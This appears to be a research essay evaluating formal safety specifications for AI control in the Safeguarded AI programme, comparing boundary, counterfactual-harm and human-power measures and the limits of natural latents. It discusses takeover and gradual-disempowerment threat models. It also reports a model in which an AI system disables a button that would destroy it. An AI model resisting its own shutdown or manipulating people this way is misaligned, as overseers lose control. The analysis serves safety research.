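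That procedure works well if everyone agrees on the purpose of the old statement. The mine owner wanted to keep his miners alive, so he would add carbon monoxide to his list. It is less clear how people should rewrite a rule about personal identity or free choice after a better theory of the mind has replaced both ideas. Their decision would depend on their values, and no fact about the two models would settle it. A specification confined to breathing, food and injury avoids most such cases, which is a good reason for Dalrymple to aim for something much smaller than all of human ethics.

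### Attempts to build readable world models

The UK's Safeguarded AI programme is the largest attempt to supply the tools. Dalrymple published the first version of its thesis in February 2024. ARIA later invited researchers, in *Backed by £59m, this programme aims to develop the safety standards*, to develop mathematical languages for world models, proofs and specifications about trajectories, with a way to update them in small steps. ARIA also wanted AI assistants to help people write and review the models, and to select sample trajectories for people to check.

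The programme first aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) gave balancing an electricity grid and optimising clinical trials as examples. So even at its most ambitious, the programme planned to begin with models of particular industries rather than one model of the whole world.

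Dalrymple had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop the machine-learning part. ARIA offered up to five teams three and a half months to write full proposals, but later cancelled this part. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, the money went to the mathematical tools instead.

ARIA (2025) gave practical reasons for the turn to cybersecurity in an interview. Engineers find out quickly whether a software change has worked, and a programme at DARPA, the American defence research agency, had shown a decade earlier that formal verification can make software meaningfully secure. The goals of the programme Dalrymple founded now include secure software and hardware, energy grids, supply chains and clinical trial design.

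Success in these fields would support the idea that people can review large formal models with help from AI, but it would be weaker evidence for the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis as a whole. Engineers designed computer chips and power grids, so they have already identified and named the important variables. A model that covers disease, ecosystems and human conflict would need variables that nobody has chosen yet. Of the fields listed, only clinical trials come close to this difficulty.

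Dalrymple has become less confident that there is enough time. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* reports that in January 2026 he told The Guardian that nobody should assume advanced AI systems are reliable, and that the science to make them so was "just not likely to materialise in time given the economic pressure". He recommended controlling and limiting the damage as the next best course. He also expected AI systems to be able to automate a full day of research and development work by late 2026. Such systems could draft formal models much faster than people can, but Dalrymple's hypothesis also requires people to understand the drafts, and people's reading speed will not rise at the same rate. By then he was also coming to think that language models had learned a concept of goodness without any formal definition.

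In a 2025 research agenda, Thane Ruthenis says he wants a method that extracts a world model from data in a form people can read, with no agent attached to it. Dalrymple's plan instead has AI systems write the model piece by piece for human reviewers. Ruthenis's approach depends more directly on the natural abstraction hypothesis, because the method would have to find concepts that people recognise without people choosing them.

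Eisenstat's theorem on condensation is somewhat encouraging for Ruthenis, because it suggests that a method that organised information well enough might arrange it as people do without copying them. But the theorem assumes that the variables are given, and a method that learned from raw sensor data would have to choose them itself. Ruthenis would also need a method whose results stay the same from run to run, unlike those of sparse autoencoders, and a way for people to tell when it has left something out.

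## Formal definitions of catastrophe: boundary violation, harm and loss of power

People who can read a formal world model still have to decide which function of its variables should stay near 0. Dalrymple's favoured candidate for property *Q* measures how far an AI system intrudes across the boundaries of living things. Two other lines of research instead measure how much worse off somebody is than they would otherwise have been, and how many different goals people can reach. None of these measures needs a list of poisons or weapons, so each might cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

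Five cases help to compare these definitions. In the first, a surgeon operates on a consenting patient. In the second, an engineered virus spreads around the world. In the third, an AI system takes over the land and fuel that people need to grow food, and people starve, although the system never touches anyone. In the fourth, an AI system persuades people to do things that lead to their deaths. In the fifth, people willingly hand over decisions to AI systems until they cannot take any of them back, and years later the systems stop maintaining what keeps people alive.

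The surgery case tests whether a condition is too strict (the left arrow around *Q*), and the other four cases test whether it is too weak (the right arrow).

### Inside, outside and the layer between

A living cell exchanges everything with its surroundings through its membrane. In an idealised cell, someone who knew the full state of the membrane would learn nothing more about the inside by examining the surroundings. A set of variables that shields a group of variables from all the others in this way is a Markov blanket. If *V* is the inside, *B* the blanket and *E* everything else, the condition is

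P(*V* | *B*, *E*) = P(*V* | *B*).

*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* applies Markov blankets to people. A person influences their own future, the environment influences its own future, and each influences the other only through a boundary between them.

Andrew Critch, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, turned this into a definition of a living system. He splits the world's complete state at each time step into four parts. *V* is the inside, which he calls the viscera. *A* is the active boundary, the features the inside mainly controls, such as the movements of a hand. *P* is the passive boundary, the features the environment mainly controls, such as the light falling on the retina. *E* is the environment. Because *A* carries influence outward and *P* carries it inward, Critch calls the boundary an approximate directed Markov blanket.

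Real boundaries leak, so he measures the leaks with two quantities:

Infiltration = Agg I( *V*ₜ₊₁, *A*ₜ₊₁ ; *E*ₜ | *V*ₜ, *A*ₜ, *P*ₜ ),

Exfiltration = Agg I( *P*ₜ₊₁, *E*ₜ₊₁ ; *V*ₜ | *A*ₜ, *P*ₜ, *E*ₜ ).

I(*X* ; *Y* | *Z*) is the mutual information between *X* and *Y* for someone who already knows *Z*. "Agg" stands for a way to combine the time steps, such as taking their average or maximum. Infiltration therefore measures, in bits, how much knowing the environment improves a prediction of the person's next inner state and actions, for an observer who already knows the person's present inner state and boundary. Exfiltration measures influence in the other direction in the same way.

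Critch adds that the inside and the boundary must together make decisions that keep this arrangement going. He represents these decisions as a rule that takes *V*, *A* and *P* and gives probabilities for the next *V* and *A*. The rule leaves out *E*, so it can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is 0.

Scott Garrabrant, whose work Dalrymple cites alongside Critch's, agreed with most of this but doubted that every feature of a boundary is either active or passive. Some features seem to be controlled by both sides or by neither. Critch replied that one could assign each feature to whichever side controls it more.

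### How a violation becomes a number

Suppose a woman sits in a room where the air may contain an odorless poisonous gas. Each time step is a minute. *E* is the state of the air, *V* is whether she is well or poisoned, and *P* is what her senses register. Rain outside causes no infiltration, because its sound reaches her thoughts only through her ears, so an observer who already knows *P* can't predict what happens to her any better by looking outside. The gas poisons her within a minute without affecting her senses, so knowing the state of the air improves the prediction. The table gives the infiltration for one minute if she is well at the start.

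| Probability of gas | Protection | Infiltration in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Mask that always works | 0 |
| 1/2 | Mask that fails one time in ten | 0.05 |
| 1/2 | None | 1 |
| 1/1,000 | None | 0.011 |
| 1 | None | 0 |

The values in the first three rows are as one would hope. The fourth is low because infiltration is an average and gas is rare. The last row shows a serious fault in the measure. If an AI system is certain to release the gas, an observer can predict the poisoning without checking the air, so the air provides no further information and the infiltration is 0.

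Part of the remedy is to score single trajectories, as Dalrymple's features require. For one minute of one trajectory, the natural score is

log₂ [ P(*V*ₜ₊₁ | *V*ₜ, *A*ₜ, *P*ₜ, *E*ₜ) / P(*V*ₜ₊₁ | *V*ₜ, *A*ₜ, *P*ₜ) ].

If gas has a probability of 1/1,000 and arrives, the score is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. If gas is certain, the score is still 0. One commentator on Critch's definition concluded that boundaries need to be based on interventions, because people judge a boundary by how it would withstand many possible events, such as bullets, and not only by the events that happen. The specification would then fix a reference distribution over attacks in advance and measure how far each attack would reach inside. But somebody has to choose the distribution, and it must include attacks that nobody has seen.

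Infiltration also depends on the length of a time step. Physical influences have to travel through space, so with very short steps a bullet is in the skin at one step and in the body at the next. An observer who knows the state of the skin then already knows about the bullet, so the infiltration is 0. With one-second steps, the bullet passes from outside to inside in a single step, so the infiltration is positive. Critch did not consider step length crucial to his general definition, but it is crucial for a feature that must detect bullets.

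The modellers could get round this difficulty with his decision rule, by checking whether the rule that described the person yesterday still describes them today. The rule would fail for anyone who had died, whatever the cause. But that includes cancer and old age, and the rule might also fail for someone who had changed their mind, so this version measures whether the person has carried on as before rather than whether anything crossed a boundary.

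### The night watchman

Dalrymple thought boundaries were a target with the right level of ambition. They are much less ambitious and less specific to humans than "human values", and he thought that, unlike a requirement to accept correction, they would not conflict with how agents work. He also hoped people could state a rule about boundaries in the terms of unfamiliar and changing world models. Critch makes a related argument from his definition of boundaries, which uses mutual information and causation. Very different observers can compute these, so he expects living systems to settle on respect for boundaries as a common norm. He calls this speculation but suspects there is a theorem behind it.

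Kolly and Segerie report that Dalrymple proposed to express most conditions in his specification as violations of Markov blankets. He accepted that this would leave out some deaths. Cancer, for example, develops inside the blanket, so a system that respects the boundary probably could not prevent it. But he expected the approach to work against violence and pandemics.

For the time after the acute risk period, he imagined a "night watchman", a single AI system that guarantees its citizens a basic level of security and does nothing else. The citizens might include AI systems as well as people. Its utility is the minimum, over all citizens, of the extent of any boundary violation and the extent of any shortfall in access to natural resources. One way to write this is

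*U* = minᵢ min(*b*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ),

where *b*ᵢ is 0 if nothing has violated citizen *i*'s boundary and negative otherwise, and *r*ᵢ is 0 if the citizen has the baseline resources and negative otherwise.

The minimum prevents the system from sacrificing one citizen for the others. If one person in a town of 1,000 has *b* = −0.3 and everyone else has 0, then *U* = −0.3, and no benefit to the other 999 can raise it. But if one person is murdered and *b* falls to −1, the worst possible value, *U* stays at −1 whether or not anyone murders the other 999. The minimum is therefore a good guide only while nobody suffers the worst violation. A system could instead compare the worst-off citizens first, then the next worst-off, and so on, so that every further death would still count.

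Dalrymple acknowledged the danger of relying on one guardian. If the night watchman ever fails, nothing else protects anyone.

### Are the blankets in the world or in the model?

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues criticise how scientists and philosophers have used Markov blankets to settle where a mind or an organism ends. Their main target is the literature on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, a mathematical theory of how living systems maintain themselves. They distinguish a "Pearl blanket" (after the computer scientist Judea Pearl), which is a property of a statistical model that helps the modeller calculate, from a "Friston blanket", which is supposed to be a real boundary in the world.

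Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the mathematics supports only Pearl blankets. Friston blankets require additional assumptions about the world, and the conclusions then depend mostly on those assumptions. According to a commentary on the paper, whether a blanket can count as a physical boundary depends on the model. The commentary also discusses conditions under which it can.

The criticism affects Dalrymple's reasons for optimism, which depend on different minds drawing the same boundaries. Every variable in a statistical network has a Markov blanket, as do half a person and a heap of stones, so a search for blankets would not single out people. His proofs are unaffected because a verifier works inside a formal world model, where a Pearl blanket is enough.

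Critch's requirement that the system make decisions that preserve itself narrows the search, and it is the kind of added assumption that Bruineberg and colleagues have in mind. But bacteria plausibly meet it too, in which case an antibiotic would violate millions of boundaries, and Critch also intends his boundaries to include national borders. Someone still has to specify which living systems' boundaries count.

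The theorem about natural latents does not close this gap. A blanket satisfies mediation between the inside and the outside, but it need not satisfy redundancy. For example, nobody could reconstruct the exact pattern of light on a person's retina from their brain alone. Without redundancy, the theorem does not guarantee that another agent's variables determine the state of the blanket. The position of a person's skin is a better candidate for a natural abstraction, because photographs from the front and from behind both show roughly where the person is. So different minds may well agree about where people are but disagree about what counts as crossing a person's boundary.

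Moving objects are also a problem for blankets. If the model's variables describe small regions of space, a blanket is a fixed set of regions and can't follow a grasshopper that may hop either left or right. The commenter who raised this example doubted that blankets were the right tool. Others suggested defining new variables, such as "the inside of the grasshopper, wherever it is", as functions of the detailed ones, much as causal abstraction does. This works, but whoever writes the function must already know how to recognise a grasshopper, so the blanket is used to measure intrusions into something people have identified by other means.

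### Boundaries and the five cases

Surgery crosses a boundary, so a rule against all crossings would forbid it. Critch discusses two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. He says the exchange crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it if Bailey's own decision rule keeps operating and leads Bailey to open up. The same reasoning covers a patient who signs a consent form, but not one who arrives unconscious after a car crash, because no decision rule is operating that could accept or refuse. Good values would still require the surgeon to operate, so the left arrow fails unless the specification also says when someone may decide for another person.

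The failure may not matter much in a stop-gap specification. If the features cover only the AI system's own actions, human surgeons can still operate. The system could not arrest an attacker or enforce a quarantine, but Dalrymple's plan might work without these abilities for a few years.

A pandemic is the easiest case. An engineered virus could enter billions of people's bodies without any decision on their part, and each infection violates a boundary. An ordinary cold does the same, so the specification needs a tolerance to distinguish them. Bits of infiltration are a poor basis for that tolerance because they measure how much the outside affects the inside, not how much damage it does. A cold with obvious symptoms could involve more bits than a trace of a slow poison that causes fatal cancer 20 years later.

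Starvation gets past the definition altogether. Nothing enters the victims, and people can die with their boundaries intact. The right arrow fails, which is presumably why the night watchman's utility includes resources. A simple resource feature for food would be

*r* = min(0, *q* / *m* − 1),

where *q* is the food a person can obtain and *m* is the minimum they need. Someone who needs 2,000 kilocalories a day and can obtain 1,500 scores −0.25. A similar feature is necessary for water, warmth and breathable air, and for insulin if the person has diabetes. People must write this list by hand, and whatever they leave out can kill them, just as carbon monoxide did in the building with the oxygen feature.

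Critch's framework offers the start of a more general answer. It includes one rule for the organism's decisions and another for how its surroundings behave. Critch says an organism survives only if its surroundings stay hospitable enough for both rules to remain valid, which he calls having a niche. A feature that protected each person's niche would cover food and insulin without naming them. But he does not say how to measure a niche, and if the world becomes less hospitable in some respects and more hospitable in others, someone has to judge which respects matter.

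Larger boundaries help a little, because seizing farmland violates the boundary of the farm or nation that contains it. But if an AI system bought every farm at a generous price, the owners would have consented, and the people who ate the food would still starve.

Manipulation is a harder problem for consent than the surgery. Words enter through the ears, which belong to the passive boundary, and the listener then decides by their own rule. This is how perception is supposed to work in Critch's model, so the infiltration is 0 even if the words lead every listener to their death. The exception that permits the surgery also permits the manipulation, because in both cases the person's decision rule produced a "yes".

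The gradual loss of control passes the test for the same reason, at least for each person considered individually. Critch also regards humanity as a living system, and wants AI to respect humanity's ability to perpetuate itself. At that scale, the test might detect that human decisions no longer explain what humanity does, but the result depends on where the modellers draw the blanket. The growing influence of AI systems that run companies and ministries counts as infiltration if the modellers place those systems outside humanity, but not if they place them inside it, as a company's accounting software is inside the company.

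### Harm as a comparison with what would have happened

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the philosophical view that an action harms a person if the person would have been better off without it. They turn this into a formula. Let *a* be the action taken, *ā* a default action such as giving no treatment, *x* the circumstances and *y* the outcome. *U* is the person's utility. The harm is

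*h*(*a*, *x*, *y*) = Σ P(*Y*_ā = *y*\* | *a*, *x*, *y*) × max(0, *U*(*ā*, *x*, *y*\*) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*)),

where the sum runs over every outcome *y*\* that the default might have produced. Given what did happen, the formula works out what would probably have happened under the default and counts only the cases in which that would have been better. Benefit is the same sum with the difference reversed.

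Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Under both, 80 per cent of patients survive. Treatment 1 kills no one, so its harm is 0. Half of the patients treatment 2 kills would have recovered without it, so its harm is 0.1. Its benefit is also higher, 0.4 against 0.3, because it saves more of the patients who would have died. In both cases the benefit minus the harm is 0.3, which equals the improvement in survival over no treatment. They prove that this equality always holds.

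An agent that cares only about survival rates is therefore indifferent between the two treatments. Subtracting λ*h* from its utility makes it prefer the first, where λ sets how strongly it avoids harm. In a model of dosing for the antipsychotic aripiprazole, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced the harm by 90 per cent and the treatment's effect by only 2 per cent. Penalizing harm therefore need not make a system useless, at least in a problem this simple.

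A safety feature based on this measure would be −*h*, which is 0 when nobody is worse off than under the default. It has the same structure as the specification in Dalrymple's 2024 thesis, and it too leaves the meaning of harm open, because it does not specify *U*. The simplest choice is to set *U* to 1 for a person who is alive at the end of the period and 0 otherwise.

With that choice, the feature covers the pandemic and the starvation without a list of viruses or foods, because it depends on whether people die, not how. It also covers manipulation if the deaths come before the period ends. This is a considerable advantage over boundaries. The gradual loss of control is harder to cover, because each transfer of a decision may leave everyone better off at the time and so have a harm of 0. To capture it, the modellers must compare the whole policy with a default policy over a period long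 enough to include the deaths.

Surgery has a harm score slightly above zero because a few patients who would have lived without it die on the operating table, so it passes only if the specification tolerates some risk. The patient's consent doesn't affect the score by itself, so a successful operation on someone who refused it counts as a pure benefit unless *U* includes the patient's wish to be left alone.

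The measured harm depends heavily on the default action. Suppose that without the system, every person has a 30 per cent chance of dying because somebody else builds a dangerous AI. A policy that kills everyone then has an expected harm of 0.7 per person, because 30 per cent of the victims would have died anyway. If the chance is 99 per cent, the expected harm falls to 0.01. The measure is therefore weakest in the circumstances for which Dalrymple designed his plan. The modellers could choose a world without any powerful AI as the default, but they would have to predict in detail a world that will never exist.

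A rival definition, which Richens and colleagues also discuss, counts an action as harmful if the person's utility falls below a default level and every other available action would have produced higher utility. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) distinguishes the counterfactual account, based on whether the person would have been better off without the decision, from the causal account, based on whether the decision was a cause of harm. Richens and colleagues object that the rival definition classifies some harmless actions as harmful and is too hard to compute except in simple models. One advantage of a default level here would be that "alive and adequately fed" is easier to state than the whole course of a world without AI.

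The left arrow fails because small changes in timing can alter who dies without altering how many die. Suppose a million of the world's 8 billion people die in road accidents each year, and a policy slightly changes when people leave home. The total stays the same, but about 999,900 of those who die under the policy would have lived without it, and about as many people live who would otherwise have died. The harm is nearly a million deaths, although the policy made nobody's journey more dangerous. Any action on the scale of Dalrymple's plan would have such effects, so no useful policy could meet a strict limit on the probability that *some* person dies who would otherwise have lived.

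One remedy is to compare each person's risk of death under the two policies. That risk is the same under both policies in this example, but the comparison again fails to distinguish treatment 1 from treatment 2. Another remedy is to count only deaths that the system causes in certain ways, and Richens and colleagues offer a version of their measure that depends on the causal path. Someone must then specify which paths count, as they must with boundaries.

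### How many goals people can reach

An AI system might also keep people safe by protecting their ability to get what they want, without knowing what that is. In 2005 Klyubin and colleagues measured an agent's "empowerment" as the greatest amount of information its actions can carry into the state of the world. If an agent has four actions that reliably lead to four different states, its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The measure does not account for whether a person could find the right action, and it does not define how to combine several people's empowerment.

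Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, replaced it with a measure of how many goals a person can attain, given their limited knowledge and their mistakes. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a similar measure from a list of axioms. A goal *g* is a set of states of the world that somebody might want. A person's capability *C* to attain it is 1 if the world is already in one of those states. Otherwise,

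*C*(*s*, *g*) = γ × E[*C*(*s*′, *g*)],

where *s*′ is the next state and γ, slightly below 1, makes later success count for less. *C* is thus a discounted probability that the goal comes about if the person pursues it. The individual's power is

*I*(*s*) = log₂ Σ *C*(*s*, *g*)²,

with the sum over all the goals that the person might have. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes of probability ½ each, has log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits. Squaring makes reliable options count for more than unreliable ones. The general formula allows exponents other than 2, but the paper argues that 2 is a natural choice.

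To combine many people, Heitzig and Potham use

*P*(*s*) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*(*s*)),

where the sum now runs over people and ξ is a positive number that sets how much the weakest count. This is a softened version of the night watchman's minimum. When ξ is large, the person with the least power dominates the sum, but every further person who loses power still lowers the total. If ξ = 1 and two people have 1 bit each, nothing that the first person gains can compensate for the second person's fall to 0. For one person's last bit to outweigh any gains by 8 billion others, ξ has to be about 33.

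Finally, a long-term measure *L* combines the present and the future:

*L*(*s*ₜ) = −log₂ E[ ( Σ γᵣ^(*u*−*t*) 2^(−η*P*(*s*ᵤ)) )^ρ ],

where the sum runs over all times *u* from *t* onwards. The factor γᵣ discounts the future, η penalises periods of low power, and ρ penalises uncertainty. Heitzig and Potham mainly study a system that tries to raise *L* without pushing it to the maximum. They mention that *L* could also serve as a constraint, for example that it must never fall below its starting value, though they warn that no policy may be able to meet it. As a safety feature, this constraint would be min(0, *L*(*s*ₜ) − *L*(*s*₀)).

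The measure deals well with starvation without anyone having to list the resources people need, because hungry people can reach few goals and people without land or fuel can reach even fewer. Surgery the patient has agreed to also passes if the specification uses the long-term measure, since the patient loses all power under the anaesthetic but gains more afterwards. But the measure does not require consent, so an operation the patient has refused could still pass, because it removes only the option of not having it and may restore thousands of others.

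A pandemic lowers measured power only if the dead stay in the calculation. Suppose ξ = 1, and one person has 1 bit of power and another has 10. Their combined score is just under 1 bit. If the weaker person dies and is dropped from the sum, the score rises to 10 bits. Modellers can prevent this by keeping everyone who was alive at the start in the sum and giving the dead 0 bits. Births then need their own rule, because each new person adds a term and lowers the total. With ξ = 1, the total falls by 1 bit if the population doubles while everyone keeps the same power. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that population ethics, and the question of who counts as human, will cause difficulties in large applications.

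The choice of goals matters too, because the 2026 formula measures freedom only if the goals are suitable. For example, a prisoner might only be able to watch the world pass through four states in a fixed order. If each state counts as a goal and γ is close to 1, all four goals are almost certain to come about, and the formula gives the prisoner nearly 2 bits, as much as someone with a free choice among four outcomes. The 2025 paper suggests choosing goals so that every possible history fulfils exactly one, which would give the prisoner 0 bits.

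The measure covers some manipulation, because false beliefs lead people to choose worse actions and so most deception lowers *C*. But the system considers all the goals people might have and deliberately ignores which ones they actually have, so persuading people to want something else does not reduce the number of goals they can reach. If it persuades them to want to die, their measured power falls only when they act on that wish. Heitzig and Potham also expect that such a system might mislead people about each other's behaviour when false expectations would help them cooperate.

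Heitzig and Potham's measure of power, *C*, can miss a gradual loss of control, although one would expect such a measure to be most useful there and they name gradual disempowerment as one of their motives. They calculate *C* under the AI system's actual policy, so an obedient assistant increases its users' measured power. People who have forgotten how to grow food, but whose machines bring them whatever they ask for, score very highly. Their score falls only if the model predicts that the machines will stop.

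As a remedy, the 2026 paper suggests making the system assume a small probability that it will start acting at random, or even working to reduce human power. People who depend on it completely would then score lower than people who could manage without it. This is the most promising treatment of the case among the three approaches, but the result depends on the probability that the modellers choose. It has to be large enough for the risk to outweigh the convenience of the machines, but not so large that the system avoids helping at all.

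The left arrow fails in several familiar situations. For example, good values may require sending a murderer to prison even though he loses most of his power. A less familiar situation involves people's reliance on an AI system. In a simple model, Heitzig and Potham find that the system usually allows people to pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, because losing it permanently would leave people with less power than they have with its help. If *L* must never fall, people who rely on the system may be unable to get rid of it without breaking the specification, even though human control over AI might well require getting rid of it. These results so far cover only small theoretical models, and Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to make the whole approach fail.

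### The price of consent

The table gives the verdicts for a specification that uses each measure by itself, and for boundaries with rules for consent and resources added.

| Case | Boundaries alone | Boundaries, consent and resources | Harm, counting deaths | Long-term power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed surgery | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted if some risk is | Permitted |
| Pandemic | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out if the dead still count |
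| Starvation | Missed | Ruled out if the list is complete | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Manipulation | Missed | Missed | Ruled out if deaths come within the period | Missed if it only changes goals |
| Gradual loss of control | Missed | Missed | Missed if deaths come after the period | Missed while the systems still obey |

A specification could require all three measures to stay near 0. It would miss only the catastrophes that every one of them misses, such as a slow and friendly transfer of control that becomes fatal after the period ends. But it would also produce every false alarm that any one of them produces, including the reshuffled road accidents and the births, and the controller would need a policy that avoids them all.

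It would also no longer be compact. Dalrymple's hypothesis concerns functions of a single trajectory, and none of these measures is such a function in its original form. Infiltration depends on a distribution over trajectories, harm on a comparison with a second trajectory that never happens, and power on what people could do if they had other goals. Each formula fits on one line, but somebody must choose its inputs: the citizens, the time step and the reference attacks for boundaries; the default and the utility for harm; and the goals and a model of human behaviour for power.

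Consent is the hardest of these additions to define formally. davidad was encouraged by the history of law, where increasingly formal rules about what counts as definitely bad have helped to reduce bad outcomes. Critch points to the Belmont Report, an American statement of ethical principles for research on human subjects, as a clear account of how a powerful institution should respect people's ability to decide for themselves. Both precedents rely on ethics committees and courts to judge whether a particular person understood what they were agreeing to, but a verifier needs a formula for making that judgment.

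The obvious formula counts a "yes" only if the person was well informed and nobody manipulated them, but manipulation was one of the things *Q* had to define. A specification could instead use the decision the person would have made after hearing everything the world model predicts. But nobody can hear it all, so someone must select and order the facts, and a capable system could often get either answer by choosing which facts come first.

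Dalrymple's rule that the system must not argue with people avoids the need for the definition by removing the system's means of persuading them. A verifier could check the rule fairly easily for a controller that only runs machinery. The rule does not protect against the gradual loss of control, in which people need no persuading because the systems really are useful.

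## Accuracy on average and coverage of the worst case

Even if people agree on a definition of harm, and an AI system writes a world model containing every variable the definition needs, a verifier can't follow every molecule and has to work with a summary. Dalrymple hopes that natural abstractions will make such summaries short. But a natural latent only has to be accurate on average under one probability distribution, whereas a safety proof has to cover every trajectory the model allows, or every distribution in a credal set. A summary can therefore be accurate on average and still omit an event that kills everyone.

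### What it costs to leave out a catastrophe

Suppose that on any given day there is a one-in-a-million chance that carbon monoxide fills the ventilated building and kills everyone inside. Let *Z* be 1 on such a day and 0 on any other. *Z* cannot provide more information about anything than its own entropy, which is

H(*Z*) = 10⁻⁶ log₂(10⁶) + (1 − 10⁻⁶) log₂(1 / (1 − 10⁻⁶)) ≈ 0.00002 bits.

Learning whether a fair coin landed heads provides 1 bit of information, about 47,000 times as much as learning whether there is a fatal leak. A summary with limited space, built only to predict well, should therefore include the coin's result and omit the leak. Yet the chance of a fatal leak over 30 years is about 1 per cent.

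Errors in the conditions for a natural latent are in the same units. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be complete records of the air in two halls of the building, and suppose that the temperature *T* explains everything the records have in common except the effects of a leak, which shows up in both. The pair (*T*, *Z*), where *Z* is whether there is a leak, is then a natural latent. *T* alone has a mediation error of only 0.00002 bits, so anyone who tolerates an error of 0.001 bits will accept it. At that tolerance, a latent can omit any event of this kind with a probability below about 1 in 15,000. In Wentworth and Lorell's example of two batches of 1,000 coin flips, the redundancy error was 0.058 bits. A latent with a mediation error that large could omit an event that happens once in 150 days.

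A bound on the average error only weakly limits the error in rare circumstances. If the redundancy error averages ε bits overall, it averages at most ε/*q* bits over any set of observations with probability *q*, because no observation contributes a negative amount. With ε = 0.001 and *q* = 10⁻⁶, this limit is 1,000 bits, which is too loose to be useful for a variable that holds one bit. Lowering the limit to 0.01 bits would require ε = 10⁻⁸. An abstraction's naturalness is therefore a reason to trust it in a disaster only if its error is much smaller than the probability of the disaster.

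### Exact latents and noise

An exact natural latent would avoid this problem. Exact redundancy requires the two parts to give the same answer for every possible pair of observations, however rare. But almost no real system has an informative latent of this kind, as *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) shows with a single bit. Let *X*₁ be a fair bit and *X*₂ a copy of it, except that 1 per cent of the time a fresh coin flip replaces the copy. The two bits still share 0.955 bits of information. But every combination of values is possible, so a function of *X*₁ that always equals some function of *X*₂ must be constant. This would be true even if the noise had a probability of one in a trillion.

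Theorists therefore have to allow errors, and in some systems the errors cannot be small. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) calculates the smallest achievable errors for two noisy measurements with a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. It measures the redundancy error as the extra information one measurement gives about the latent once the other is known. When the measurements are almost perfectly correlated, no latent keeps both this error and the mediation error below about a fifth of a bit. A latent with that much error could miss an event that has a 3 per cent probability.

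This floor does not apply to every system. In the earlier example of a bag with two types of coin, 500 flips identify the type almost without error because the types are so far apart. The author suspects that this partly explains why minds and other systems store information in discrete symbols. This clear separation is also a reason to prefer safety features with sharply separated states, such as alive and dead, where they can be found.

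### The tiny-mixtures counterexample

The translation theorem for natural latents assumes that two agents make exactly the same predictions about what they observe. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth, 2024) shows by counterexample that agents whose predictions differ only slightly need not have latents with nearly the same content.

Imagine a channel that transmits a million random bits. *X*₁ is the input and *X*₂ is the output. If the channel works, the output equals the input. If it is broken, the output is random and has nothing to do with the input. Alice is almost certain that it works and Bob is almost certain that it is broken, but each gives the other possibility a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵:

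P_Alice = (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰) P_works + 2⁻⁵⁰ P_broken,

P_Bob = 2⁻⁵⁰ P_works + (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰) P_broken.

For Alice, the million-bit message itself is a natural latent. Mediation holds exactly, and redundancy fails by about 2⁻⁵⁰ × 10⁶ bits, which is less than a billionth of a bit. For Bob, a constant that contains no information is a natural latent, with a mediation error of about the same size. Their latents differ by a million bits of information, even though the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their distributions is only about 50 bits in either direction. The divergence is this small because 50 bits of evidence would move either of them to the other's view.

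If the message has *N* bits and the mixing probability is 2⁻ᴹ, the divergence is about *M* bits, the errors are about *N*/2ᴹ, and the latents differ by *N* bits. *M* only has to be comfortably larger than log₂ *N* to keep the errors small, so the difference between the latents cannot be bounded by a fixed multiple of the divergence.

Something similar could happen in the building. While air circulates between the halls, its composition is a natural latent over them. If a fire closes the dampers in the connecting duct, "the air in the building" no longer has one composition, so a concept that is natural under ordinary conditions can stop being natural in a disaster.

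Several commenters doubted that the counterexample reveals a defect. One pointed out that a short report of a decisive experiment can rightly change how scientists divide up the brain, even though the report contains far less information than a brain. They also doubted that realistic differences in training data resemble the difference between Alice and Bob. They added that people with two incompatible theories usually keep a separate set of concepts for each, and a probability for which one is right. Another commenter expected such sudden changes at certain points, but wanted those points to be very rare.

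These replies are convincing if the aim is to explain how minds work. They are less reassuring for a safety specification, because people write it using concepts that fit the situation they expect, but it must keep its meaning in one they consider almost impossible.

### A partial repair

The post suggests three possible solutions. One is to measure the difference between the agents differently, since Alice and Bob do hold very different views. Another is to define naturalness under a single true distribution that both agents try to approximate. The third is to choose the latent more carefully, and a July 2024 addition to the post proves a bound for one such choice.

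The chosen latent, *X*′, is a noisy copy of the whole system. To make it, one redraws each of the *n* parts at random from its distribution given all the other parts. If *P* and *P*′ are the two agents' distributions, then

E[ D( *P*(*X*′ | *X*) ‖ *P*′(*X*′ | *X*) ) ] ≤ *n* × D( *P*(*X*) ‖ *P*′(*X*) ).

If the agents' predictions are close, their latents are also close. In the counterexample, the bound is 2 × 50 = 100 bits. Alice and Bob still disagree about how likely each value of the latent is, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value would reveal about the channel. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* calls the bound mediocre because it grows with the number of parts.

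The repair does not help with catastrophes, because it still averages. Suppose two agents agree about everything except the probability of the fatal leak, which one puts at 10⁻⁶ and the other at 10⁻⁹. The divergence between them is about 0.0000085 bits, so the bound guarantees that their latents over two halls differ by at most 0.000017 bits on average. The agents may still disagree completely about whether the leak deserves any attention.

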